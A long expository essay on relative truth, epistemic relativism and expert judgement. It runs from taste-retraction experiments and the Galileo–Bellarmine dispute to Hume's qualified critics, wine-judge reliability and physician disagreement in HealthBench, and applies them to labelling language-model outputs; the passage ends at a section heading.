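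In a third experiment, with 297 participants, he added two comparison cases to each story. In one, the person liked the thing throughout, and in the other, the person had never liked it but had once said he did.

| Liked it then / likes it now | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / no | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Yes / yes | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| No / no | 5.96 | 4.25 |

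The "false" column is strong evidence against MacFarlane's account of how people talk. Participants readily called a claim false when it had been false from the start, but they treated a change of taste almost like no change. The other column is weaker evidence, because even when the claim had always been false, the average of 4.25 was not clearly different from the midpoint of the scale. People may simply dislike telling others that they are *required* to take something back. Kneer draws the stronger conclusion that assertion has no rule of retraction. If he is right, MacFarlane loses the support he wants, whatever "tasty" means.

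Research on "might" raises the same issue, because MacFarlane also applies his theory to claims about what might be so. Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, told 130 participants about a mobster, Fat Tony, who fakes his own death. An expert who has seen the planted evidence says on television that Fat Tony might be dead. Participants knew that he was alive, but they were much more inclined to call the expert's claim true than false, whereas they should have called it false if its truth depended on the assessor's information.

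In another of Knobe and Yalcin's experiments, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and then an email shows that he is in Berkeley. Participants did not think that she had said anything false, but they agreed that it would be appropriate for her to take it back. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, questioned the word "appropriate", since an act can be appropriate without being required. He repeated the experiment with 159 participants and found average agreement of 5.75 for "appropriate" but only 3.41 for "required". Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, independently reached similar conclusions. Kneer reports that her averages for "required" were close to 3.2 among English speakers and 2.9 among Spanish speakers. Sally may take the remark back only to stop people from treating Boston as a possibility, which she can do without admitting that what she said was false.

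Not all the results agree. Dinges and Zakkou described someone who says that a chewing gum called Yumble isn't tasty and later changes their mind. They asked participants how likely they would be to give each of two replies about the earlier remark. The replies were "What I said was false. Yumble is tasty" and "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty." Both scored around the middle of a scale from 0 to 100.

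Kneer thought the second reply, the contextualist one, sounded confused, so he changed its ending to "At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty". With 239 participants, that reply scored above 80 and the relativist one below 25. The new ending may have helped, because it states a fact that everybody in the story accepts. In a further version with 182 participants, both replies mentioned the past and the present, and the contextualist reply still scored above 75. But the relativist reply now included the words "tasty to me now", which bring in the contextualist's reading of the sentence. Neither version is a perfectly fair comparison, though the large gap in both is hard to explain by wording alone.

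Averages can also hide differences between people. *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals* (2021) found substantial individual variation in earlier results on "might". After participants were sorted by how they used the word, its experiments gave some of the first evidence that judgements of truth shift as relativists predict. Answers also varied in Kneer's first fish-stick experiment, where an average of 2.24 with a standard deviation of 2.02 is possible only if some participants answered 6 or 7. The spread was smaller in his third experiment, so people who answer this way may be few.

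Other researchers have questioned whether the theories fit the data. Khoo and Philips (2017) offer evidence on "might" that they think challenges existing forms of both contextualism and relativism. Beddor and Egan, in *Might do better* (2018), present data that favour a more flexible relativism, in which the question under discussion limits which standpoint counts. For taste, Wyatt and Ulatowski (2024), in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, criticise MacFarlane's explanation of why retraction matters and propose a different framework for interpreting Kneer's results.

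On balance, most English speakers seem to judge an old remark about taste by the taste the speaker had at the time. This counts against MacFarlane's view but not clearly against Kölbel's, which Kneer classes as nonindexical contextualism. Kneer acknowledges that his 2021 experiments do not show which kind of contextualism is correct. Ann and Ben may still be disputing one claim that is true for her and false for him.

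### Accounts that do without relative truth

Expressivists need neither two claims nor relative truth. In the simple version that Kölbel takes from A. J. Ayer, "licorice is tasty" expresses a liking and, like a cheer, is neither true nor false. Ann and Ben then don't disagree in belief, but they can still clash if they have to share one bag of sweets, because they can't both get what they want.

Simon Blackburn's more sophisticated expressivism allows logical relations between "tasty" and "not tasty", so Ann and Ben do disagree. Kölbel replies that one can then prove again that Ann or Ben is mistaken, this time without using the word "true". The proof needs only the principle that if licorice is not tasty, it is a mistake to judge that it is, which an expressivist of this kind should accept. The reply seems right, but expressivists could restrict this principle just as Kölbel restricts his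 own.

MacFarlane points to retraction as the sign that people in ordinary conversation use a notion of truth that depends on the assessor. Wright objects that people also retract claims simply because better evidence arrives. He imagines climbers in mist who see a peak and say that it could be the summit, then learn from the map that the summit was not visible from there. They withdraw the claim because the evidence misled them. A relativist needs cases in which people withdraw a claim even though their original grounds were not misleading, and Wright doubts that ordinary talk distinguishes these two kinds of retraction.

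Wright suggests that it may be enough to describe when people call something tasty and what makes them stop, an approach he calls minimalism. Someone who enjoys a pâté can say either "I like this pâté" or "This pâté is delicious". But she may have to withdraw "delicious" if she has just cleaned her teeth, if her reactions keep changing, if nobody else likes it, or if she learns how the geese were treated. Wright proposes that the point of the word is to mark responses that are stable, morally acceptable and open to others to share. He asks whether relative truth has anything left to explain once we know all this.

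MacFarlane gives part of an answer in the last chapter of *Assessment Sensitivity*, which Kyriacou describes in a review of the book. If people had to defend old remarks by the standards they held at the time, they would have to remember those standards. It is easier to judge everything by their present taste and drop whatever no longer fits. Kyriacou calls this speculative, and Kneer's participants didn't follow the easier rule. Zakkou (2019) argues in *Denial and retraction* that contextualists can also explain retraction and replies such as Ben's "No, it isn't" by adding an account of what speakers convey beyond the literal content.

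### Whether Ann and Ben still disagree

Dugas argues that Kölbel's account rules out the genuine disagreement he wanted to preserve. If Ann and Ben genuinely disagree, they contradict each other, so their beliefs cannot both be true. But Kölbel makes truth relative so that both beliefs can be true, which means Ann and Ben do not genuinely disagree. He can't easily drop the requirement that disagreement involve contradiction, because he rejected contextualism for failing to meet it.

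A relativist can reply that two contradictory beliefs are never both true *in the same perspective*. MacFarlane claims to preserve this, since Ann's acceptance and Ben's rejection can't both be accurate from any one context of assessment. Dugas finds this too little for disagreement. Suppose one person lives in a possible world where Trump won the 2016 election and another in a world where he lost. Each is right about the election in their own world, and we wouldn't say that they disagree. Kölbel had already noted that people who talk to each other always share a world but may have different perspectives. This difference explains how Ann and Ben can get into an argument about the same bag of licorice, but it doesn't settle whether their argument is a disagreement.

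Dugas's other objection is that relative truth defeats the purpose of arguing about taste, which is to exchange reasons and correct one another. Ann can correct Ben only by showing him that licorice is tasty by *his* standard, and it isn't. If she persuaded him anyway, he would hold a belief that is false for him. Once both understand this, they have no reason to keep arguing. MacFarlane concedes that such a dispute cannot be resolved unless someone's standard changes.

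Moruzzi also holds that people disagree in order to reach agreement by reasoning or by inspecting the facts, and that MacFarlane's account leaves this out. But he defends relativists against the charge that anyone who accepts their theory should withdraw a claim about taste that is false by someone else's standard. In his example, two people dispute whether a cappuccino tastes good, and a friend then persuades them both that truth about taste is relative. The one who likes it can still say it tastes good, because under MacFarlane's rule she must withdraw her claim only if it is untrue by her own standard.

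The futility of arguing about licorice does not seem a serious problem. Kölbel agrees that argument is valuable because it leads people to pool what they know, and that it usually depends on their assuming somebody is wrong. He thinks the most sensible language makes this assumption for some subjects and not for others. Ann and Ben can usefully check that they ate the same sweet, but after that they have little left to argue about. Futility would be a much more serious problem on a subject where people need to find out who is right.

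### Seventy votes in a hundred

Suppose 100 raters say whether licorice is tasty, 70 say yes, and a data team stores the result as "tasty: 0.7". What this number means depends on what the raters were claiming.

Suppose a team asks 100 raters whether licorice is tasty, and 70 say yes. If "tasty" means tasty to the speaker, the raters have answered 100 different questions and may all be right, so the label only counts the people who like licorice. If "tasty" means tasty by the standard of the raters' group, they have all answered the same question, and each vote is evidence about that standard. On a simple expressivist account, 70 raters have expressed a liking and 30 a dislike, and their answers are neither true nor false.

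On Lasersohn's account, and on nonindexical contextualism, the raters all responded to the same claim, which is true for 70 of them and false for 30. The 0.7 is the share of raters for whom the claim is true. It is not the probability that the claim is true, because the claim has no truth value apart from a judge for the team to be uncertain about. If the raters are a fair sample, a reader picked at random has about a 70 percent chance of liking licorice, but this is a prediction about the reader and can be wrong.

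On MacFarlane's theory, whether a label is correct depends on the taste of the person assessing it. An engineer who hates licorice should say that the 70 raters who liked it were mistaken, and one who loves it should say the same of the 30 who didn't. A rater who has stopped liking licorice since last year should withdraw the vote she cast then, whereas on either kind of contextualism that vote remains correct for the taste she had at the time. A team that records who cast each vote and when can avoid choosing between these theories.

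Under Wright's minimalism, if "nobody but you likes that" is a reason to stop calling a food delicious, then the votes are also relevant to whether Ann should use the word, though not to whether she likes the food. A split of 70 to 30 suggests that many people share her liking for it, but far from all.

### Why a dose is different

Suppose the same hundred raters judge whether a dose of a medicine is safe for a particular patient, and again 70 say yes. The dose either is or isn't safe for her, so the team can sensibly ask how likely it is that the 70 are right. Here too, that probability differs from the 70 percent who said yes. If each rater is right only 55 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the dose was initially as likely to be safe as not, then after a 70 to 30 split the odds that it is safe are about 3,000 to 1. If the 70 all copied the same faulty table, their votes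 may provide no more evidence than a single vote.

The argument for relativism about taste started from the believer's own reactions. Licorice is tasty for Ann because of how she reacts when she eats it, so it would be senseless to require Ben to agree with her. Whether a dose is safe depends on the drug and the patient's body, including her weight and the state of her kidneys, not on the rater's reactions. The dose may be safe for one patient and dangerous for another, but every rater should accept both facts. Kölbel's rules therefore do not allow the raters' perspectives on the dose to differ, and his proof shows that if two raters contradict each other about the same patient, one of them is mistaken.

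Changing one's mind about taste also differs from changing one's mind about a fact. Ann liked licorice as a child and no longer does, but she need not have overlooked anything back then. A rater who used to think the dose safe and now thinks it dangerous, for the same patient in the same condition, has to say that she was wrong before, however good her reasons were.

A judgement of safety can still depend partly on what people value. Two raters may agree that a drug causes nausea in one patient in ten and disagree about whether pain relief is worth that risk, and perhaps neither is mistaken. But if one says the rate is one in ten and the other says one in a thousand, they can't both be right. A team that asks only "Is this dose safe?" won't know which kind of disagreement it has recorded.

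## Galileo, Bellarmine and disagreement about what counts as evidence

People who agree that a question has one correct answer can still disagree about what counts as evidence for it. A standard example in philosophy is the dispute between Galileo Galilei and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome, over whether the earth moves around the sun.

In 1610 Galileo began to publish what he had seen through his telescope. His most important discovery was that Venus goes through a full cycle of phases, like the moon, which suggests that it circles the sun. Galileo took this as support for Copernicus, who had argued in 1543 that the earth circles the sun too. But the Bible speaks of the sun rising and setting, and Bellarmine thought Christians had to take those words literally. In March 1616 the Church's censors suspended Copernicus' book "until corrected".

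Bellarmine did look through the telescope, contrary to the popular story that he refused (Vanrie and Van Dyck 2021, *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*), and he also consulted the Jesuit astronomers in Rome. He accepted Galileo's observations but not the conclusion Galileo drew from them.

In *Cardinal Bellarmine's Letter to Foscarini*, written in April 1615 to a friar who had defended Copernicus, Bellarmine accepted that astronomers could calculate as if the earth moved, but said that a model that gives the right positions may still be false. He added that the early Church Fathers had all read the biblical passages about the sun's motion literally. If someone truly demonstrated that the earth moves, he wrote, it would be better to admit that we had misunderstood scripture than to deny what had been demonstrated, but he very much doubted that anyone could do so.

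Bellarmine had some reason to doubt that there was a demonstration of the Copernican system. In a rival model by the astronomer Tycho Brahe, the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. This model predicts the same phases of Venus as the Copernican one, so the phases were evidence against Ptolemy's older system but did not favour Copernicus over Tycho. Galileo knew he had no demonstration yet. He expected further discoveries to supply one and urged the Church not to commit itself in the meantime.

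### Rorty's claim and epistemic relativism

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty asked what determines that scripture is not an excellent source of evidence about the heavens. He argued that we cannot answer by calling astronomy a scientific matter and scripture a religious one, because that sharp distinction became common ground only later, as a result of Galileo's victory. He thought no neutral standard made one man rational and the other not, and he compared Galileo and Bellarmine's quarrel to the political one between Kerensky and Lenin.

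Paul Boghossian made epistemic relativism more precise in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), a book he wrote to refute it. In *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa* (2008), he restates the view as three claims, in which an epistemic system is a set of principles about what justifies what.

1. There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of information justifies.
2. Someone who says "this evidence justifies that belief" can hope to speak truly only if she means that it does so according to the epistemic system she accepts.
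3. There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make one of them more correct than another.

According to these claims, telescope observations justify Copernicus' theory under Galileo's system but not under Bellarmine's, and there is no further fact about whether they really justify it. The word "relativism" also has narrower uses. Leiter (2026), in *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux*, quotes Boghossian as now using it for the view that epistemic values always depend on moral or practical ones.

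Epistemic relativism is a view about justification, while truth relativism is a view about truth. Galileo and Bellarmine could both accept that the earth either moves or does not, and that one of them was therefore wrong. Neither suggested that it moved for Galileo but not for Bellarmine, as licorice might be tasty for Ann but not for Ben. (Physicists treat motion as relative to a frame of reference, but people who disagree about scripture can use the same frame.) An epistemic relativist can say that both men's beliefs were justified and that one was false. Jurors who convict an innocent person on skilfully forged evidence likewise have a justified but false belief.

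A philosopher could also apply truth relativism to the claim that Galileo's observations justify Copernicus' theory. That claim would then be true as Galileo assesses it and false as Bellarmine assesses it, but the claim that the earth moves would still have the same truth value for everyone.

### The argument from circularity

The best argument for epistemic relativism is that neither side in a dispute about what counts as evidence can defend its standards without using them. In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane lists the principles that Boghossian attributes to Galileo and Bellarmine. Galileo trusts what he sees in suitable conditions, draws logical consequences from what he believes, and expects regularities to continue. Bellarmine follows the same principles but also accepts the Bible as God's revelation.

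Bellarmine can defend trust in the Bible by citing the Bible's own claim to be reliable, which is plainly circular. Galileo has a similar problem, because he can only defend trust in people's eyes by appealing to more things that people have seen. To defend the expectation that regularities will continue, he would have to say that they have continued so far, which assumes the same principle.

1. If there are absolute facts about justification, people can come to have justified beliefs about them.
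2. To have such beliefs, people would have to justify their own system, and they can do this only by using it.
3. A circular defence justifies nothing, since the other side can give one too.
4. So there are no absolute facts about justification.

One could reject the first premise and say that the facts exist but are hidden from us. Boghossian thinks this would be an uninteresting victory, so he defends circular justification instead. He argues that we are entitled to use the system we already have before we have justified it, because otherwise nobody could justify anything. We lose this entitlement only if we meet a coherent and fundamentally different system whose track record gives us reason to doubt our own.

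Ernest Sosa objected that a stubborn Bellarmine who had never doubted revelation would seem to be as entitled to his system as we are to ours. Boghossian accepts that people can be justified in believing incorrect principles, but says he needs to show only that they can also be justified in believing correct ones. Vanrie and Van Dyck reply that being entitled to use a system does not enable anyone to establish that it is absolutely correct. Boghossian calls circularity the hardest problem in his book and doesn't claim to have solved it. Still, the argument falls well short of establishing relativism, because one person's standards may be better than another's even if neither person can prove that to the other.

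Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, also doubts that relativists can explain what justification is. When Galileo says that his observations justify Copernicus' theory, he is making a claim about what it is reasonable to believe. The relativist's version, "According to the system I accept, they justify it", only reports what follows from Galileo's system, so Bellarmine could agree with it without changing his own beliefs.

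Gideon Rosen tried to help the relativist by treating a system as a set of rules for forming beliefs. A person holds these rules because she thinks they are reliable, and she is committed to dropping any that turn out not to be. Boghossian answers that reliability then provides a measure of which rules are correct, and relativists deny that such a measure exists. Boghossian seems right, at least about people who choose their sources to get true answers.

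### Whether Bellarmine made an exception for the sky

Boghossian also denies that Bellarmine had a fundamentally different system from Galileo's. Bellarmine read the Bible with his eyes, expected it to contain the same words the next day, and used logic to work out what followed from them. Yet Boghossian says he let scripture override observation about the make-up of the heavens while trusting observation on earth. This would make sense only if he saw some relevant difference between the two, but he also trusted his eyes about the heavens when he saw that the sun was shining. So either his system contained an arbitrary exception, or he believed on ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God. In the second case, he and Galileo shared a system and could have discussed how good that evidence was.

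MacFarlane objected that principles can conflict without making a system incoherent, because each gives only provisional support that another can outweigh. Boghossian replied that he had never denied this, and that he was objecting to where Bellarmine drew the line.

But Bellarmine seems to have relied on both scripture and observation for the earth and the heavens alike. In his letter, he applied scripture to earthly matters when he said it would be heretical to deny that Abraham had two children. He also trusted his eyes about the heavens. He wrote that someone on a departing ship knows that the shore only appears to move, but that we clearly experience that the earth stands still, and that our eyes are not deceived when they judge that the sun moves.

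Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, draws on historians of the dispute to show where Galileo and Bellarmine disagreed. Both believed that the Bible was the word of God and contained no errors, and both would reinterpret a passage if someone demonstrated that its literal meaning was false. Both would follow scripture on questions beyond demonstration, and Galileo's example was whether the stars are alive. They disagreed about claims that had not been demonstrated but might be later. Bellarmine would keep to the literal reading in the meantime, while Galileo would suspend judgement. Bellarmine also probably doubted that anyone could ever demonstrate the earth's motion.

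Boghossian is right that Bellarmine shared Galileo's ordinary standards, but the charge that Bellarmine made an arbitrary exception to them does not fit his letter. The history is also awkward for Rorty, because two men who agreed about so much are not an obvious example of fundamentally different systems. Kusch replies that a system is a whole web of beliefs and principles, and that two systems differ fundamentally when it is hard to imagine a rational supporter of one converting a rational supporter of the other. But this test measures how hard it is to persuade someone, and persuasion can be hard even when one side has better standards.

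Vanrie and Van Dyck defend a more modest view. They think Galileo and Bellarmine inherited the same tradition, which did not make clear what to do with telescopic discoveries, and extended it in different but equally rational ways. They also think it would have been irrational to ignore the telescope altogether, but leave open whether such limits on what is rational are themselves absolute. This view is much easier to accept than Boghossian's three claims, and it may be all that the history can support.

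MacFarlane suggests another way both could have been justified. Suppose Galileo starts with even odds that the earth moves, while Bellarmine, who trusts the literal reading, starts at 1,000 to 1 against. Both then learn of an observation that is ten times as likely if the earth moves as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, Galileo should move to 10 to 1 in favour and Bellarmine to 100 to 1 against. Both have updated correctly, though they still disagree. Three more independent observations of the same strength would bring Bellarmine to 10 to 1 in favour. The phases of Venus could not shift the odds between Copernicus's model and Tycho's, because both models predict them.

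Boghossian objects that if people may start from any odds they like, the craziest beliefs can count as justified. The proposal also treats the rule for updating as correct for everyone, so it isn't relativism as he defines it.

### Two raters who trust different sources

Suppose a language model gives a user 2:10 pm as the time of tomorrow's high tide at a harbour. One rater checks the national tide table, finds the same time and marks the answer correct. Another checks a local fishing guide, finds 3:10 pm and marks the answer wrong.

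The raters' disagreement is no evidence that the time of high tide is relative to the rater. We would expect the same disagreement if there were one time and one of the sources were an hour out, perhaps because a printer forgot about summer time. Even an epistemic relativist who thinks that each rater is justified by her own standards should say that at least one of the two labels is false, because the label is supposed to record whether the model was right about the tide, not how reasonably the rater reached her verdict. The grounding here is evidential, and each verdict is only as reliable as its source.

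A vote would not settle which source is better. A vote among astronomers in 1615 would probably have gone against Copernicus, who had relatively few followers among them. If 80 of 100 raters use the fishing guide because it comes first in their search results, their votes are no stronger evidence than one vote. Asking the raters to vote on the sources instead would again be circular if each rater judged a source by whether it agrees with the one she already trusts. The raters' preference would be better evidence if many of them had sailed from the harbour by the guide for years without running aground, because it would then reflect experience of the tides.

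A record of checked predictions is more useful. As with the fever in Plato's dialogue, the team can wait and see. If the table comes within ten minutes of the observed tide on 29 days out of 30 and the guide does so on 4, the team has good reason to prefer the table for tides at that harbour. So does the rater who used the guide, if she chose it because she thought it was accurate. Kusch argues that people can test beliefs about what leads to truth only against the background of a system, and the raters do have to trust a clock and their own eyes. But both already do, so they have a check they can both accept without needing a standpoint outside every system.

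Such a record can't decide between two sources that make the same predictions, as Copernicus and Tycho did about Venus. A good record on tides is little evidence that the same publisher is right about medicines, or about a shipwreck in 1850 that nobody can now check. And no such record will convince someone who doubts that past accuracy is any guide to the future.

It can also fail if a rater never counts an error against her source. Galileo and Bellarmine both held that if the Bible seemed to contain a falsehood, the reader must have misunderstood it. A source treated this way can never acquire a bad record. If the rater decides after each wrong prediction that she must have misread the tide guide, thirty days of checking tides on the quay will not change her mind, though the results would still give the team a good reason to discount her verdicts.

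## Hume's wine tasters and the appeal to qualified judges

If past accuracy can show which tide table to trust, it may also show which people to trust. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) argues that some people judge beauty better than others, even though there seems to be no fact about beauty to get right.

Hume considers the view that only one of a thousand different opinions about a fact can be true, but a thousand different feelings about the same poem can all be right, because a feeling doesn't represent anything in the poem. He agrees that beauty is not a quality in things themselves, but he observes that nobody treats all tastes as equal when two writers are far apart in quality. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife.

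### The key in the cask

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*, in which Sancho Panza boasts about his family's palate. Two of his relatives tasted a large cask of wine that everyone expected to be excellent. One called it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other said the same but tasted iron instead. People laughed at them both, until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

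The key is strong evidence that the two men tasted something real that the others had missed, but it also suggests that each man missed what the other found. Hume calls a taste delicate when nothing escapes it and it picks out every ingredient, so neither man quite meets his definition. Their reports together described the wine better than either did alone.

Both men said the wine was good apart from the taint, but nothing found in the cask, including the key, could show whether they were right. It also couldn't show that a hint of leather makes a wine worse, since some drinkers enjoy it. The verdicts "leather" and "iron" were evidence of something that did not depend on the tasters, but "good" was a further claim.

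Hume wanted something that could settle disputes about literature as the key had settled the one about the wine, and he proposed general rules drawn from what has pleased people in many countries and ages. To convince a bad critic, we show him a rule, give him examples in which he feels its effect himself, and then prove that it applies to the passage he misjudged. Hume says the critic must then admit that the fault is his. This is less conclusive than a key, because the rule rests only on what people have enjoyed, and a critic who still likes the passage can say that he has found an exception. Hume even says that if the Italian poet Ariosto's supposed faults really pleased readers, they could not be faults.

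### The marks of a true judge

Hume lists five marks of a qualified critic. The last column below gives examples, which are not Hume's, of how someone might check for each mark without first deciding which works are good.

| Mark | What happens without it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | The critic notices only the most obvious qualities | Add a trace of some ingredient and see if he detects it |
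| Practice | His verdicts are confused and hesitant | Ask how much work of this kind he has studied |
| Comparison | He admires trivial beauties | Ask how many other kinds he knows |
| Freedom from prejudice | Friendship, enmity or local custom decides for him | Hide the author's name and see if his verdict changes |
| Good sense | He can't see how the parts of a work serve its purpose | Give him a plot or an argument with a flaw in it |

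People with all five qualities are rare, and Hume says their joint verdict is "the true standard of taste and beauty". Scholars disagree about how much weight to give that sentence. Friday's *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste* (1998) finds hints of several standards in the essay, including rules, an ideal spectator and the test of time. The joint verdict is the standard that most resembles the judgment of a panel of expert raters.

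Hume's appeal to qualified judges looks circular, because it defines good books as the ones good critics admire, and we seem to recognise good critics by the books they admire. Hume raises the problem himself and calls it embarrassing. He answers that whether someone has good sense, a delicate imagination and no prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. Judging by the table, his answer is mostly right.

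Hume's account becomes partly circular again when he explains how to confirm that someone's taste is delicate. He says the best way is to appeal to works that people across nations and ages have agreed to admire. But he also says that people of delicate taste influence everyone else, so their approval generally prevails. If critics taught the public to admire Homer, the public's admiration is not independent evidence that the critics were right.

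Noticing more also doesn't guarantee liking the right things. Hume responds that everyone values the character he describes, but this doesn't explain why a reader should adopt a critic's preference over her own. A better reason comes from his remark that many people see little beauty by themselves but enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. A critic who tells a reader to go back and listen to the rhythm is predicting what she will enjoy. The prediction can be wrong, like the doctor's forecast in Plato's dialogue, and a critic whose predictions are usually right is worth listening to. But he has no authority over a reader who has listened carefully and still dislikes the poem.

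Hume concedes that no standard can reconcile differences in taste that come from temperament, age or country and are blameless on both sides. A man may prefer Ovid, a poet of love, at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. One reader loves comedy and another tragedy, and people respond more warmly to characters who live as they do. True judges differ in age and temperament too, so they may not reach a joint verdict on these points. It may also be hard to tell a blameless difference from a defect. A twenty-year-old may find Tacitus dull because of their age, or because they haven't read him with much attention.

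### Making something so and detecting it

Philosophers now put Hume's kind of standard in a general form:

*x* is *C* if and only if suitable judges in suitable conditions would judge *x* to be *C*.

Here *C* might be "red", "funny" or "offensive". A property is response-dependent if a thing has it *because* suitable judges would respond in that way. The formula alone doesn't show that a property is response-dependent, since it would also be true if the judges were very good at detecting *C*. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the acts pious, whereas Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are already pious.

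Crispin Wright devised a test, which he calls the order of determination, to decide between these two directions. Under this test, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes it, judges make things *C* only if the formula meets four conditions.

1. Anyone who understands the word can know by reflection alone that the formula is true.
2. The formula describes the suitable conditions in definite terms, such as daylight and normal eyesight, and not as "whatever it takes to get the answer right".
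3. The description does not assume any facts about which things are *C*.
4. Nothing else explains why the formula meets the first three conditions. People who judge that they are in pain are right because they feel it directly, not because their judging creates the pain.

Wright also rewrites the formula so that it applies only when the conditions for judging are already suitable. Otherwise it would give the wrong color for a chameleon that is red in a dark room but turns green when someone switches on the light to judge it.

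He thinks "red" passes the test. A colour-blind observer, or one in a dim room, can still be wrong about colour. Tomatoes would not change colour if everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, because the judges who count are normal observers as they actually are now.

"Square" fails this test because observers only detect that something is square. To judge an object's shape, someone has to look at it from several sides and assume that it keeps its shape in the meantime. Several observers looking at once might avoid that assumption, but we would still trust a ruler over all of them. We learn from experience, not from the meaning of "square", that careful looking agrees with measurement.

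Moral words fail for a different reason. Wright considers the judgement that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A suitable judge would need sound moral principles, but we can't say which principles are sound without already taking a view on moral questions. Wright concludes that moral qualities are like neither colours nor shapes.

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, describes what detecting a fact would involve. If two photographs of one scene conflict, a camera was faulty or someone misused it. Similarly, if judges are detecting a fact and they disagree, at least one of them must have gone wrong. The fact should also explain more than people's beliefs about it. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish stay near the bottom, why a walker slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. By contrast, Wright can make no sense of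 a joke that is funny but that no human being could ever recognise as funny.

Mark Johnston objected to Wright's test, arguing that facts about colour explain our judgements. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, gives Johnston's argument. Suppose John believes that a tomato is red because it *is* red. If we replace "it is red" with "people in good conditions judge it to be red", the explanation stops working, since it would explain John's judgement by the fact that people like him make it. The argument assumes that two claims can replace each other in an explanation if we can know by reflection that they are equivalent, which is plausible but not certain. "Nauseating" may be a safer example than "red", because we don't explain a person's nausea by saying that the food was nauseating.

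The test gives a clear result for the iron in Sancho's wine, because the iron was in the cask whether or not anybody tasted it. The result for "good" is less clear. Most of Hume's marks of a qualified judge are definite and don't assume which wines are good. But a person can understand "good wine" and still suspect that practised tasters have learned to like strange things. So the formula is not obviously true by reflection, and showing that the judges' approval makes the wine good would take a further argument.

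### Wine judges who met the same bottle three times

An expert's verdict is of little use if the same expert gives a different one ten minutes later. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of statistics and oceanography, owned a winery in California and wondered why wines like his won gold at one competition and nothing at another, according to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*. He persuaded a large California competition to let him test its judges.

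*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports tests of 65 to 70 judges each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10 percent of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

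Hodgson had an interest in the outcome, but it is hard to see how that could have made a judge give one bottle three different scores. The study's design also rules out differences between the judges' tastes or between the bottles as explanations. A follower of Protagoras could say that each score was accurate about how the wine tasted at that moment, but a buyer who sees a gold medal wants to know how the wine will taste at dinner. The study is less damaging to Hume, who required a calm mind, a suitable time and close attention, because tasting thirty wines in a row hardly meets those conditions.

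A second analysis, quoted in Goode's *Are wine competitions reliable?* (2009), compared 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47 percent won gold in at least one, and 84 percent of those gold medallists won no award in at least one other. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the repeated samples, because competitions may differ in their standards.

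In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson then proposed that a judge should reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 to be called an expert. Weighted kappa measures consistency, with 1 as perfect. It allows for chance and counts large discrepancies more heavily than small ones. Fewer than 30 percent of the judges in two studies would have reached 0.7. The threshold is Hodgson's own choice, but any team that collects ratings could easily run a test of this kind.

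### Physicians who disagree about medical answers

Medicine should suit expert raters better than wine does, because there are facts about what harms a patient. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. Physicians helped write its criteria, and physicians also judged whether particular answers met them.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consisted of a conversation, a model's answer and one of 34 criteria, which usually two physicians marked as either "met" or "not met". They disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

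Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians answered "met" 77 percent of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65 percent of cases. The physicians' agreement was only a little over a third of the way from that chance level to full agreement.

Unusually harsh or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement. Differences in how readily physicians said "met" accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the labels. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent, and neither accounted for the remaining 81.8 percent. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The physicians may still have differed in accuracy, since two of them can say "met" equally often while one is right far more often. The analysis could not measure this because it had no independent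 record of the right answers.

Missing information mattered more. For a subset of 8,526 cases, physicians working as a group had separately marked what kind of uncertainty each conversation involved.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to how often physicians disagreed, perhaps because they can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should say so. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, and this may be because each physician imagined a different patient. But these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better questions.

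No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can say how much of the rest is inconsistency of the kind Hodgson found, but it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. They also cite MedHELM, a 2026 evaluation of medical models, in which clinicians' ratings agreed with one another at 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a panel of language models agreed with the clinicians at 0.47. The panel's figure measures only how closely it matched the clinicians, who can be wrong themselves, so it doesn't prove that the panel had better medical judgement.

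### What better raters can achieve

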